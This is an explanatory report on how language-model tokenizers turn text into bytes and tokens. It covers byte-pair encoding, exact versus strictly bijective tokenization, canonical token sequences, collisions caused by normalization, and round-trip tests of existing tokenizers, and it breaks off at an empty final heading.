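# Bijective tokenization for language models and its robustness to token manipulation

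## How text becomes bytes and bytes become tokens

Tokenization converts text into tokens, the units a language model works with. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A token usually stands for a short run of text, such as a common word or a word ending, and has an ID number. A model's vocabulary is the finite set of all its tokens. A tokenizer consists of two functions, an encoder that turns text into a token sequence and a decoder that turns a token sequence back into text. Tokenization is bijective when these functions pair texts and token sequences one to one, so that every text has exactly one token sequence and every token sequence has exactly one text. Most tokenizers in use meet only half of this condition because of how they are built, a process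 that starts below the level of letters, with bytes.

### Characters as bytes

A byte is a group of eight binary digits (bits) and has one of 256 values, from 0 to 255. Computers store text as a byte string, which is a finite sequence of bytes. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and UTF-8, the format of nearly all web pages, turns each number into one to four bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), the internet standard for the format, defines four patterns for these bytes. The numbers below are hexadecimal (base 16, with the letters A to F as extra digits), so two digits make one byte, and each x stands for one bit of the character's number.

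| Character number | Bytes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx |
| 80 to 7FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| 800 to FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |
| 10000 to 10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx |

The letter A has the number 41, which falls in the first row, so its encoding is the single byte 41. The Japanese character 日 ("sun" or "day") has the number 65E5, or 0110 010111 100101 in bits, which falls in the third row. Filling in the places gives 11100110 10010111 10100101, which is the byte string E6 97 A5.

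The rows do not overlap, so each character has exactly one valid encoding. Yergeau's standard had to ensure this explicitly, because the two-byte pattern can also hold small numbers. A decoder that doesn't check for this will read the bytes C0 80 as character number 0, whose proper encoding is the single byte 00. The standard forbids such padded forms and requires decoders to protect against them, because a program that screens text for a forbidden character in one form can miss it in the other. Tokenizers have much the same problem with tokens instead of bytes.

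Many byte strings are not valid UTF-8. The byte values C0, C1 and F5 to FF never occur in valid UTF-8, and a byte that continues a character cannot stand alone.

### Why models read tokens instead of bytes

A model could read bytes directly, with a vocabulary of 256, but its sequences would be much longer. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical token at around four bytes, so a byte-level model has about four times as many positions to process for the same text. Attention, the operation that relates the positions of a text to one another, requires computation that grows with the square of the length (*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, 2026), so four times the length takes roughly sixteen times the computation. Generating text is also slower, because a model normally produces its output one unit at a time, a bottleneck that *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction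 With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) aims to remove.

Whole words would make sequences shorter still, but there are too many of them. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) counted 1.75 million distinct word forms in a German corpus of about 100 million words, and that list still lacked 1,079 of the words in a separate test text. Splitting the corpus into characters reduced the vocabulary to 3,000 but lengthened the corpus to 550 million units. As a compromise, they split words into pieces, which produced 112 million units from a vocabulary of 63,000 and covered everything in the test text.

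The case against bytes has weakened. Wang and colleagues trained byte-level and token-level models from scratch and found that the byte-level ones predicted text better when both had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With equal training compute, the token-level models predicted better at every amount of compute tested, even though the byte-level models had two training aids that the others lacked. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a way to convert existing token-based models into byte-level ones that takes little extra training and leaves them competitive on standard benchmarks. The vast majority of language models still use words and word fragments.

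### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Those fragments usually come from byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it for machine translation. BPE has a learning stage, which runs once before the language model is trained, and an encoding stage, which runs on every text after that.

The algorithm starts by splitting words into their smallest symbols. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in the corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and adds that merge to the end of a list. It repeats these steps for a preset number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues print a short program with a toy corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e + s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair s + t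 also occurs nine times, and in this example ties go to the pair that comes first in the corpus. The table shows six merges, without the end-of-word symbol that the original version attached to each word.

| Merge | Count | low (×5) | lower (×2) | newest (×6) | widest (×3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1. e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
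| 2. es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3. l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4. lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 5. n + e | 6 | low | low e r | ne w est | w i d est |
| 6. ne + w | 6 | low | low e r | new est | w i d est |

The corpus has shrunk from 79 letters to 35 symbols. Each merge added one entry to the vocabulary, which grew from ten letters to sixteen entries. Old entries stay in the vocabulary, so "es" is still a token even though every occurrence of it in the corpus is now part of "est".

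To encode a word that was not in the corpus, such as "lowest" or "nest", the encoder splits it into the same smallest symbols and applies the merges in the order the algorithm learned them.

| After merge | lowest | nest |
|---|---|---|
| start | l o w e s t | n e s t |
| 1. e + s | l o w es t | n es t |
| 2. es + t | l o w est | n est |
| 3. l + o | lo w est | n est |
| 4. lo + w | low est | n est |
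| 5. n + e | low est | n est |
| 6. ne + w | low est | n est |

The word "lowest" becomes two tokens, "low" and "est". The result for "nest" depends on the order of the merge list. The letters n and e start out next to each other, and n + e is one of the merges, but by the time the tokenizer reaches that merge, the e is already part of "est". If n + e were first on the list, the result would be "ne", "s", "t".

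The vocabulary alone does not determine how a word splits. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki) observes that BPE does not work through a string from left to right and needs a notion of priority. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) shows how three procedures split the word "quantize" differently with the same vocabulary. Merging in the learned order yields "qu", "an" and "tize". Searching for the fewest tokens yields "quant" and "ize", and always taking the longest match from the left yields a split that begins with "quanti". Each procedure is deterministic, meaning it returns the same split every time.

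WordPiece and Unigram are two other common schemes. WordPiece repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the remaining text, so with the toy vocabulary above it would split "nest" into "ne", "s" and "t". Unigram gives every token a probability and chooses the split whose probabilities have the largest product. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes BPE as the de facto standard for language models and says Unigram is relatively rare because it is harder to implement and takes more resources.

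Sennrich and colleagues started from characters, so a character that never appeared in the training text had no token. Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 byte values instead, so it can encode any byte string, if only as single bytes. A tokenizer with *m* merges has 256 + *m* tokens before any extra tokens are added. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, report that most current open models use either byte-level BPE or a tokenizer from the SentencePiece library that falls back to single bytes when necessary. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. Merges are based on frequencies in one corpus, so they shorten some text more than other text. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a finding that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

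### Cutting text into chunks first

Before applying merges, encoders normally use a fixed rule to cut the text into chunks, typically words, numbers and punctuation marks. This step is called pre-tokenization, and the merges then apply only inside each chunk. GPT-2's rule puts the space before a word into the same chunk as the word, so "lowest newest" becomes "lowest" and " newest".

Sennrich and colleagues kept merges within words for efficiency. If no pair can cross a word boundary, the algorithm can learn from a list of distinct words with their counts, as in the toy corpus, and need not go through the running text again and again. There is a useful side effect, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, describe: a word gets the same tokens whatever words stand around it. (With a rule like GPT-2's this holds for the word together with its leading space. The same word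 at the very start of a text is a different chunk.)

The rule also forces some splits that no merge can undo. Zheng and colleagues cite Llama 3.1, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0", whereas a person would group from the right and write 1,000,000. SuperBPE, a recent variant that Schaeffer and Koyejo examine, enforces these boundaries for the first part of learning and then drops them, which produces tokens that span several words.

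### Token IDs and the way back

The model receives text as a list of ID numbers. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "Hello" is 15496 and " World", including its leading space, is 2159 (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024, *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism*). Vocabularies also contain special tokens, which represent control information, such as the beginning of a text or of a user's turn, rather than ordinary text.

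Decoding is much simpler than encoding. The decoder looks up the bytes for each ID and joins them in order, without using the merge list or the pre-tokenization rule. A decoder that does only this is a concatenating decoder. It has to join the bytes before converting them to characters, because a token may contain only part of a character. Geng and colleagues show this with the Chinese character 你 ("you"), which is E4 BD A0 in UTF-8. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes it as two tokens, 19526 for the bytes E4 BD and 254 for the byte A0, and neither is valid text alone.

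An encoder with a fixed merge list produces one token sequence for a given string, but the decoder joins the bytes of any sequence it is given, so different sequences can decode to the same string. In the toy vocabulary, the encoder turns "nest" into "n" and "est", but "ne", "s", "t", the sequence "n", "es", "t", and the four single letters all decode to the same word. For "lowest" there are nine such sequences. GPT-2 has a single token for "aaaa" (ID 24794), but two copies of its "aa" token (ID 7252) decode to the same string. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. The encoder returns none of them, but anyone who can give a model token IDs directly can use them.

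## What it means for a tokenization to be bijective

The toy encoder produces one token sequence for "nest", but four sequences decode to that word. Let τ (tau) be the encoder, which maps a byte string s to a token sequence τ(s), and let κ (kappa) be the decoder, which maps a token sequence t to a byte string κ(t). *Tokenisation is NP-Complete* (2024) defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary, an encoder and a decoder that concatenates tokens, so the vocabulary determines κ but not τ.

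A tokenizer may satisfy both of the following conditions, one of them, or neither.

- **String round trip:** κ(τ(s)) = s for every byte string s.
- **Token round trip:** τ(κ(t)) = t for every token sequence t.

The two look like one statement read in opposite directions, but neither implies the other.

### From string to tokens and back

A tokenizer that satisfies the string round trip is exact. Exactness has two consequences, and both proofs are short.

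The encoder τ is injective, meaning that no two distinct strings receive the same token sequence. If τ(s) = τ(s′) for two strings s and s′, then applying κ to both sides gives κ(τ(s)) = κ(τ(s′)), and by exactness s = s′.

The decoder κ is also surjective, because for any string s, the token sequence τ(s) decodes to s.

Exactness places no condition on token sequences that the encoder never produces. With a concatenating decoder, it only requires τ(s) to be one of the sequences whose bytes join to form s, so any rule for choosing among them works. The three ways of splitting "quantize" that Sawada and Goyal compare can therefore all be exact, although they give different results.

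### From tokens to string and back

The token round trip has the same consequences with the roles of strings and token sequences swapped. If κ(t) = κ(t′), applying τ to both sides gives t = t′, so no string has two token sequences, which rules out ambiguity. Every token sequence t is also the encoding of the string κ(t), so no sequence goes unused.

A tokenizer can pass the token round trip and still lose information. For example, a tokenizer might have the 26 lowercase letters as its vocabulary and an encoder that lowercases text before splitting it into letters. Any sequence of these tokens decodes to a lowercase string and encodes back to the same sequence, so the token round trip holds. But "Nest" and "nest" both encode to "n", "e", "s", "t", which decodes to "nest", so the string round trip fails for "Nest". Lowercasing is one of several causes of such collisions in real tokenizers.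 BPE, by contrast, satisfies the string round trip but fails the token round trip.

When both conditions hold, each function undoes the other, and the tokenization is strictly bijective.

An encoder can give every string its own token sequence and still leave most sequences unused, because there are infinitely many strings and infinitely many sequences. If both collections were finite and equal in size, giving each string a different sequence would be enough to make the encoder bijective. For example, an encoder that gives 100 strings 100 different sequences uses every sequence if only 100 exist.

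### Two meanings of "bijective" in the literature

Some tokenizer research uses "bijective" for a weaker property. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) treats the encoder and decoder as stochastic maps, which assign each input a probability distribution over outputs. An ordinary function is the special case in which a single output has probability 1. The paper defines a tokenizer as exact when encoding and then decoding returns the original string with certainty, and as bijective when it is exact and its encoder is an ordinary function. The decoder then has to invert the encoder only on sequences that the encoder produces, so ordinary BPE meets this definition.

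Gastaldi and colleagues' definition fits the statistical problem they set out to solve. A language model trained on encoded text learns a distribution over token sequences. They prove that if a model learns this distribution perfectly in the limit of more and more data, its decoded output will have the same distribution as the original text exactly when encoding and then decoding leaves the text's distribution unchanged. A tokenizer that swaps two equally frequent strings can meet this condition for one particular distribution, but only an exact tokenizer meets it for every distribution. The result doesn't require that decoding a token sequence and encoding it again return the same sequence, because a perfect model would give zero probability to any sequence the encoder never produces, although real models give such sequences some probability.

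A text can have more than one token sequence even when BPE is called bijective. In an example from the same paper, the tokens are "t", "h", "e", "th" and "he". Three sequences decode to "the", and the encoder can return only one of them. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict definition, under which a bijective tokenizer must satisfy both round trips, and states that BPE is not bijective. The two papers share five authors, so they disagree about what "bijective" means, not about how BPE behaves.

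Other papers use different terms for the same behavior. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) calls the decoder "only a left inverse" of the encoder, meaning that decoding an encoded text returns the text, but encoding a decoded token sequence may not return that sequence. Geng and colleagues describe the encoder as injective but not surjective. In this report, "bijective on canonical sequences" refers to the property that Gastaldi and colleagues define, and "strictly bijective" means that both round trips hold with no permitted token sequence excluded.

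### Why an exact tokenizer is bijective on canonical sequences

A token sequence is canonical if the encoder produces it for some string. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu et al., 2025) proves that an exact tokenizer with a deterministic encoder is a bijection between the set of all strings and the set of all canonical token sequences.

The proof has to show that each function undoes the other on these two sets. For strings converted to tokens and back, this is exactness. The proof of the other direction starts with any canonical sequence t.

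1. By the definition of D, there is a string s with t = τ(s).
2. Decoding gives κ(t) = κ(τ(s)), which equals s by exactness.
3. Encoding again gives τ(κ(t)) = τ(s), which is t.

Decoding any canonical sequence and encoding the resulting text therefore returns the same sequence. The argument does not depend on merges, so it also applies to encoders that take the longest match or split text into chunks first.

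The converse is also true. If τ(κ(t)) = t, then t is what the encoder produces for the string κ(t), so t is canonical by definition. A sequence is therefore canonical if and only if it passes the round-trip check, meaning that decoding it and encoding the result returns the same sequence.

Geng and colleagues, who call canonical sequences "proper" and all others "improper", point out that checking a BPE sequence for merges that could still be applied misses some non-canonical sequences. In the toy vocabulary, this check catches "n", "es", "t", because the merge list contains es + t. It misses "ne", "s", "t", which is not canonical either, because no merge on the list applies to it. Here n and e were merged first, although e + s comes earlier in the merge list. The round-trip check catches both sequences because it decodes them to bytes and tokenizes the bytes again.

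The check has to work on bytes throughout. Common tokenizer libraries convert decoded bytes to text and suppress errors when the bytes are not valid UTF-8, which can change the string before it reaches the encoder. Vieira, Liu and colleagues wrote their own BPE implementation for this reason.

### The canonicalizing map

Decoding and then encoding is also useful as an operation in its own right. This operation, written φ(t) = τ(κ(t)) or φ = τ∘κ, takes any token sequence t to the canonical sequence for the same string. The table shows some of the examples that Vieira, Liu and colleagues give from GPT-2's tokenizer.

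| Token sequence t | IDs | φ(t) | IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| t he | 83, 258 | the | 1169 |
| th e | 400, 68 | the | 1169 |
| th x | 400, 87 | th x | 400, 87 |
| Th ing | 817, 278 | T hing | 51, 722 |
| Th inging | 817, 14146 | T hing ing | 51, 722, 278 |

The first two sequences decode to the same string, so φ maps them to the same canonical sequence. The sequence "th", "x" is already canonical, so φ leaves it unchanged. In the last row, φ turns two tokens into three, which shows that a canonical sequence need not be the shortest one for its string.

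φ is idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. For any t, φ(t) is an output of τ, so it is canonical, and φ leaves canonical sequences unchanged. In symbols, φ(φ(t)) = τ(κ(τ(κ(t)))). By exactness, κ(τ(κ(t))) = κ(t), so the expression reduces to τ(κ(t)) = φ(t).

Token sequences that decode to the same string form a group. Exactness ensures that every string has a group and that every group contains exactly one canonical sequence. φ maps every sequence in a group to the canonical one. A tokenization is strictly bijective when every group contains only one sequence, in which case φ leaves every sequence unchanged.

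### A complete example with three tokens

A very small tokenizer illustrates all of this. Its strings consist of only two byte values, written a and b. Its vocabulary has three tokens, "a", "b" and "ab", and its merge list has one entry, a + b. The table gives every token sequence that decodes to each of the 2³ = 8 strings of length three.

| String | Canonical sequence | Other sequence |
|---|---|---|
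| aaa | a a a | |
| aab | a ab | a a b |
| aba | ab a | a b a |
| abb | ab b | a b b |
| baa | b a a | |
| bab | b ab | b a b |
| bba | b b a | |
| bbb | b b b | |

There are twelve sequences for eight strings. The string round trip holds in every row, but the token round trip fails for the four sequences on the right. For example, "a", "a", "b" decodes to aab, which encodes to "a", "ab".

All four of the extra sequences have the token "a" directly before the token "b", and none of the canonical ones do. The same holds for sequences of any length. The encoder merges every a that has a b right after it, so its output never contains the token "a" followed by the token "b". Conversely, if a sequence never has the token "a" directly before the token "b", then every a followed by a b in the decoded string must come from a single "ab" token. The encoder would put "ab" tokens in exactly those places,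 so the sequence is canonical.

Forbidding "a" directly before "b" therefore removes four of the twelve sequences and leaves eight, exactly one for each string. This changes only which sequences are permitted; the encoder, decoder and vocabulary stay the same. A decoder that simply concatenates tokens will still join "a" and "b", so the model or the surrounding software must enforce the rule. Deleting the token "ab" from the vocabulary would also leave eight sequences, but every string would then take as many tokens as it has bytes.

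Without the rule, the surplus of token sequences over strings grows with length. Let T(n) be the number of token sequences that decode to n bytes. The last token is either "a" or "b", with n − 1 bytes before it, or "ab", with n − 2 bytes before it. So T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + T(n − 2), which gives 2, 5, 12, 29 and 70 for n = 1 to 5. At ten bytes there are 5,741 sequences for 1,024 strings. At twenty bytes there are 38,613,965 sequences for 1,048,576 strings, so fewer than 3 percent of the sequences are canonical. Vieira, Liu and colleagues note that, in general, the canonical fraction of all token sequences up to a given length shrinks exponentially as that length increases.

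### Counting the sequences for one string

In the three-token example no string of length three has more than two sequences. Real vocabularies offer far more choice. GPT-2's has a token for every run of one to four a's, as Geng and colleagues show. The string "aaaa" has three gaps between its letters, and at each gap a token either ends or doesn't. All 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations are therefore possible:

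| Number of tokens | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | aaaa |
| 2 | aaa a, aa aa, a aaa |
| 3 | aa a a, a aa a, a a aa |
| 4 | a a a a |

Of these eight, the encoder returns only the first.

A string of n bytes has n − 1 gaps between bytes, so it can have at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ token sequences if every token contains at least one byte and no two tokens have the same bytes. Ordinary text has far fewer, because most runs of letters are not tokens. "Hello, world" has twelve bytes and so a maximum of 2,048 sequences, but Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues count 78 with GPT-2's vocabulary.

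The number of token sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the text, because independent choices multiply. In the toy vocabulary, "lowest" has nine sequences and "nest" has four, so "lowestnest" has 9 × 4 = 36. A text with k separate stretches that each allow at least two splits has at least 2ᵏ token sequences, and k tends to rise in proportion to the text's length.

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues show with just two tokens, "a" and "aa", that the number of token sequences for a string can grow exponentially with its length. A sequence for n letters ends either in "a", after a sequence for n − 1 letters, or in "aa", after a sequence for n − 2 letters. Each count is therefore the sum of the previous two, which gives the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on). They grow by a factor of about 1.618 per letter, somewhat slower than the doubling that the paper states.

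A string has finitely many token sequences only if no token decodes to the empty string. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a token sequence can't be longer than the text it decodes to, which leaves finitely many candidates. If the decoder drops some special tokens, anyone can insert any number of them into a sequence without changing the decoded string, so each string has infinitely many token sequences.

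### Four tokenizers under both conditions

Byte-level BPE is exact but fails the token round trip, for the reasons above. The same is true of Unigram when it always returns the most probable split and its vocabulary covers every byte.

WordPiece can fail both conditions. The original tokenizer of the language model BERT had an unknown token for any text that the vocabulary could not express. Different unfamiliar characters all became this one token, so the decoder could not tell which one to restore. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* describes a repair that converts the tokenizer to bytes and adds any single-byte tokens missing from the vocabulary. This restores the string round trip, but the token round trip still fails because taking the longest match chooses one of several possible splits.

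Unigram can also draw a split at random, which exposes a model to several token sequences for the same text during training. Every split decodes to the original string, so the tokenizer remains exact. Encoding the decoded string again may produce a different split, so the token round trip fails. Such a tokenizer is not bijective even in the weaker sense, because the canonical set contains every split that the encoder might draw rather than one per string. Gastaldi and colleagues call this ambiguity stochastic, since it is deliberate. They reserve "spurious" for cases where the encoder is deterministic but the model gives probability to sequences that the encoder would never produce.

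A tokenizer with exactly 256 tokens, one for each byte value, satisfies both conditions for byte strings. Each byte corresponds to exactly one token, so a byte string can be tokenized in only one way. If only valid UTF-8 text counts as a string, some token sequences don't correspond to any string, such as the single token for the byte A0.

The examples in the table use the toy vocabulary for "nest".

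| Tokenizer | String round trip | Token round trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | Holds | Fails: "ne", "s", "t" comes back as "n", "est" | Bijective on canonical sequences |
| WordPiece with an unknown token | Fails: 日 and 你 can both become the unknown token | Fails: "n", "est" comes back as "ne", "s", "t" | Collisions and ambiguity |
| Unigram with sampling | Holds | Fails: the encoder may draw another split | No collisions, deliberate ambiguity |
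| Single bytes | Holds | Holds | Strictly bijective |

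## When different strings become the same tokens or the same text

An exact tokenizer never gives two strings the same token sequence, so the tokens that enter a model determine the text they came from. A lot of ordinary software relies on this. A log can store token IDs alone, and anyone with the tokenizer can recover the text later. A cache that files answers under the token sequence of the question will not return the answer to a different question. A filter that blocks certain token sequences will not block a harmless text because it shares its tokens with a forbidden one. (It may miss a forbidden text that arrives as an unfamiliar token sequence, but ambiguity causes that, not collisions.)

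A collision breaks these guarantees. If an encoder gives "10²" and "102" the same tokens, nobody can tell from the log which one a user typed, and the cache may return an answer about 102 to a question about 10². The model can't recover the difference, because it receives only the tokens.

### How encoders lose information

BPE merges only group bytes, so they never map two different strings to the same tokens. Such collisions usually come from a clean-up step that many encoders run before the merges. If that step turns two strings into one, the encoder returns the same tokens for both. Gastaldi and colleagues point out that an encoder can therefore be injective in its abstract definition but not in the code that implements it.

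Unicode normalization is one such step. Unicode often has several ways to write the same visible character. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalization replaces such variants with one standard form. The form called NFKC also substitutes plainer characters, so "10²" becomes "102" and the single character "…" becomes three periods. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (Nawaz, Fareed and Sadaf, 2026) explains that the SentencePiece library applies a version of NFKC by default. SentencePiece is designed so that decoding returns the normalized text, which matches the original string only if normalization leaves that string unchanged.

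Encoders that lowercase text ("Nest" becomes "nest") often also strip accents (é becomes e). An encoder that does both gives "Résumé" and "resume" the same tokens.

Replacing two spaces with one doesn't change the meaning of prose, but removing indentation can change what a Python program does, because indentation determines which lines a condition applies to. An encoder that discards line breaks and indentation gives the same tokens to two programs that differ only in whether their last line is indented. WordPiece tokenizers lose spacing too, because they typically split text at spaces and punctuation marks without recording where the spaces were. "Hello, world" and "Hello , world" therefore become the same three tokens.

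The unknown token can stand for both 日 and 你, but it leaves a visible mark in the token sequence. Some encoders instead drop characters they can't represent, leaving no mark. Nawaz and colleagues found two tokenizers for Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India, that deleted up to 0.41 and 0.85 percent of the characters in the test texts. Neither produced any unknown tokens, so the usual quality measure, the share of unknown tokens, didn't detect the deletions.

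A tokenizer can also change text by design. Turkish suffixes change their vowels to match the word they attach to, and a rule-based tokenizer called TurkishTokenizer gives all variants of a suffix the same token. *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026) shows that TurkishTokenizer splits "saatlerde" ("at the hours") into "saat", "lar" and "da", which decode to "saatlarda", a word that does not exist.

### What a collision does to a model's estimates

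Gastaldi and colleagues prove that a model can learn the true distribution of texts, p, only if encoding and then decoding leaves p unchanged. Encoding the training data turns p into a distribution τp over token sequences. As the data grows, the model produces estimates q₁, q₂, q₃, … that approach τp, and decoding turns each estimate qₙ into a distribution κqₙ over texts. A lemma in the paper shows that decoding preserves convergence, so κqₙ approaches κτp. A sequence can't approach two different limits, so the decoded estimates approach p if and only if κτp = p.

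Their numerical example has three texts, here named A, B and C, and an encoder that uses two token sequences, t and u.

| Text | True probability | Encoder gives | Decoder returns | Probability after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | t | B | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | u | C | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | u | C | 0.8 |

B and C both encode to u, so u has probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The decoder turns every u into C, which doubles C's probability. It also turns t into B instead of A, so A's probability falls to 0 and B's becomes 0.2. If the decoder were repaired to turn t into A, A would return to 0.2, but B would fall to 0 and C would stay at 0.8. More training data does not help, because even a perfect model converges to these values.

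The damage depends on which texts occur. If C were the only text in use, the same tokenizer would do no harm. A decoder could also choose between B and C with equal probability, but this is correct only when the two are equally common, as they are here.

Collisions can also make a model look better than it is. Researchers often compare models with different tokenizers by bits per character, the number of bits a model needs to encode a test text divided by the number of characters in it. Lower is better. If the tokens omit part of the text, the model has less to predict, but the bits are still divided by the full number of characters. Şakar trained small language models with seven tokenizers and equal compute. The WordPiece model had the best score, 1.380 bits per character against 1.411 for byte-level BPE, but its tokens did not record whether a punctuation mark was attached to the word before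 it, so Şakar does not treat the two scores as comparable. Şakar's own tokenizer, Morpheus, had benefited from the same effect. In the first version of the paper, it ranked first among reversible tokenizers with 1.425, but a preprocessing step had removed punctuation. When Şakar restored the punctuation and reran the experiments, Morpheus scored 1.451 and fell behind byte-level BPE.

### Round-trip tests of existing tokenizers

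The usual test for such losses encodes and decodes sample texts and checks that they come back exactly. A tokenizer can fail this test without having collisions. For example, a decoder that added a stray space after every token would fail even if every string had its own token sequence. In practice, most failures come from the clean-up steps above, which do cause collisions.

Şakar ran the test on 30,204 inflected Turkish words, 5,000 unedited lines of text and 14 lines chosen to be difficult, with code, emoji, tabs and irregular spacing. The BPE and Unigram tokenizers in the table are SentencePiece models with NFKC normalization.

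| Tokenizer | Words recovered | Lines recovered | Difficult lines recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | 100% | 100% | 14 of 14 |
| Morpheus | 100% | 100% | 14 of 14 |
| BPE | 100% | 98.7% | 7 of 14 |
| Unigram | 100% | 98.7% | 7 of 14 |
| WordPiece | all but one word | 24.2% | 3 of 14 |
| TurkishTokenizer | 95.4% | 0% | 0 of 14 |

Almost every tokenizer looks exact on single words, and the differences appear only in running text. BPE and Unigram split text by different methods but have identical scores because they share a clean-up step. Şakar concludes that the failures of BPE, Unigram and WordPiece come from preprocessing, and that a SentencePiece model without normalization would avoid most of them. Şakar's byte-level BPE passes every test because it has no normalizer.

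Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test, in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*, on the first 100 characters of randomly chosen news articles. The GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and tiny_starcoder_py tokenizers passed, as did a SentencePiece tokenizer, but the vicuna-68m tokenizer failed. Passing on such a sample establishes little, as the SentencePiece result shows, because the opening of an English news story rarely contains a superscript or a tab.

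Timor and colleagues studied this problem because it affects speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. When the two models have different vocabularies, the drafts have to pass between them as text. A clean-up step that normally changes only the user's prompt then also applies to text the models have generated, so the resulting tokens may not match the ones already accepted. This mismatch significantly affected how many drafts the large model accepted. To handle it, they find the longest overlap between the old and new token sequences and keep only what follows it.

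Nawaz and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing fourteen existing tokenizers on 117,186 Sindhi sentences from four collections. The tokenizers of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, BLOOM and Llama 3.2 lost no characters. Those of XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 lost at most 0.004 percent in any collection, and five tokenizers made or adapted for Sindhi lost between 0.002 and 0.08 percent. Only the two tokenizers that silently deleted characters lost more.

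The test behind these figures is lenient. Nawaz and colleagues applied NFKC to both the original and the decoded text and removed all whitespace before comparing them, so the test can't detect NFKC changes or whitespace changes, the two most common kinds of loss. Their own tokenizer applies NFKC to everything it encodes and still has a measured loss of zero. The test also counts a sentence as damaged only if it comes back shorter. One tokenizer with a vocabulary of 43 entries produced unknown tokens 14 percent of the time, yet its measured loss was below 0.08 percent.

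*TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a collection of tokenizer measurements, recommends reporting both the exact-match rate and the character error rate. The exact-match rate is the share of texts that come back unchanged after encoding and decoding. The character error rate is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the decoded text into the original, divided by the original's length. Many failed matches with an error rate near zero suggest small, systematic changes such as normalization, while a high error rate suggests that the tokenizer can't represent the text. The exact-match rate is more relevant for caches and logs, because a collision may barely affect the error rate. For example, changing "10²" to "102" in a line of 1,000 characters gives an error rate of only 0.001, even though the line is now identical to one that originally contained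 "102".

### Different bytes that display as the same text

A byte-level tokenizer without a clean-up step has no collisions, and its decoder returns the right bytes for any token sequence. But software still has to convert those bytes to text for people to read, and this conversion can lose information too.

Software that decodes invalid UTF-8 can stop with an error, drop the invalid bytes or replace them. Deployed tokenizers usually replace them with the replacement character (U+FFFD), which appears as a question mark in a black diamond. GPT-2's two tokens for 你 each appear as one replacement character when decoded alone, so a reader can't tell them apart. Encoding the displayed text again doesn't restore the original token, because the replacement character has its own UTF-8 encoding, EF BF BD. A log that has to distinguish such outputs must therefore store bytes or token IDs.

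Dropping the invalid bytes is riskier. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning in the Unicode standard that joining the text on either side can change its meaning, which is especially dangerous when the text contains program code.

The same paper proves that a vocabulary with even one token that is not valid UTF-8 can always produce invalid output, because that token alone is a permitted sequence. Byte-level vocabularies and those that fall back to bytes for rare characters both contain such tokens, and every model family that Firestone and colleagues examined uses one of these two types. A vocabulary made only of whole characters and longer pieces of valid text would avoid the problem, but it needs thousands of basic entries for acceptable coverage. The theorem also assumes that any token may follow any other, so it does not rule out software that blocks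 invalid continuations during generation.

Another theorem in the paper confirms that software must join the tokens' bytes before converting them to characters. Several programs that run language models and stream their output converted the bytes too early and showed garbled text.

SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a formal grammar, failed for a related reason. It checked the output character by character, but a symbol such as ∀ (bytes E2 88 80) may be split into two tokens, E2 88 and 80. After the first token, there is no complete character to check, even though the output so far is a valid beginning. Firestone and colleagues tested the tool by asking a model to answer each of 100 tweets with a single emoji, and the old version crashed on all of them. After they rewrote the grammar check to work on bytes, it crashed on none, and the model chose the right emoji for 62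 percent of the tweets.

### Whether the model itself merges different inputs

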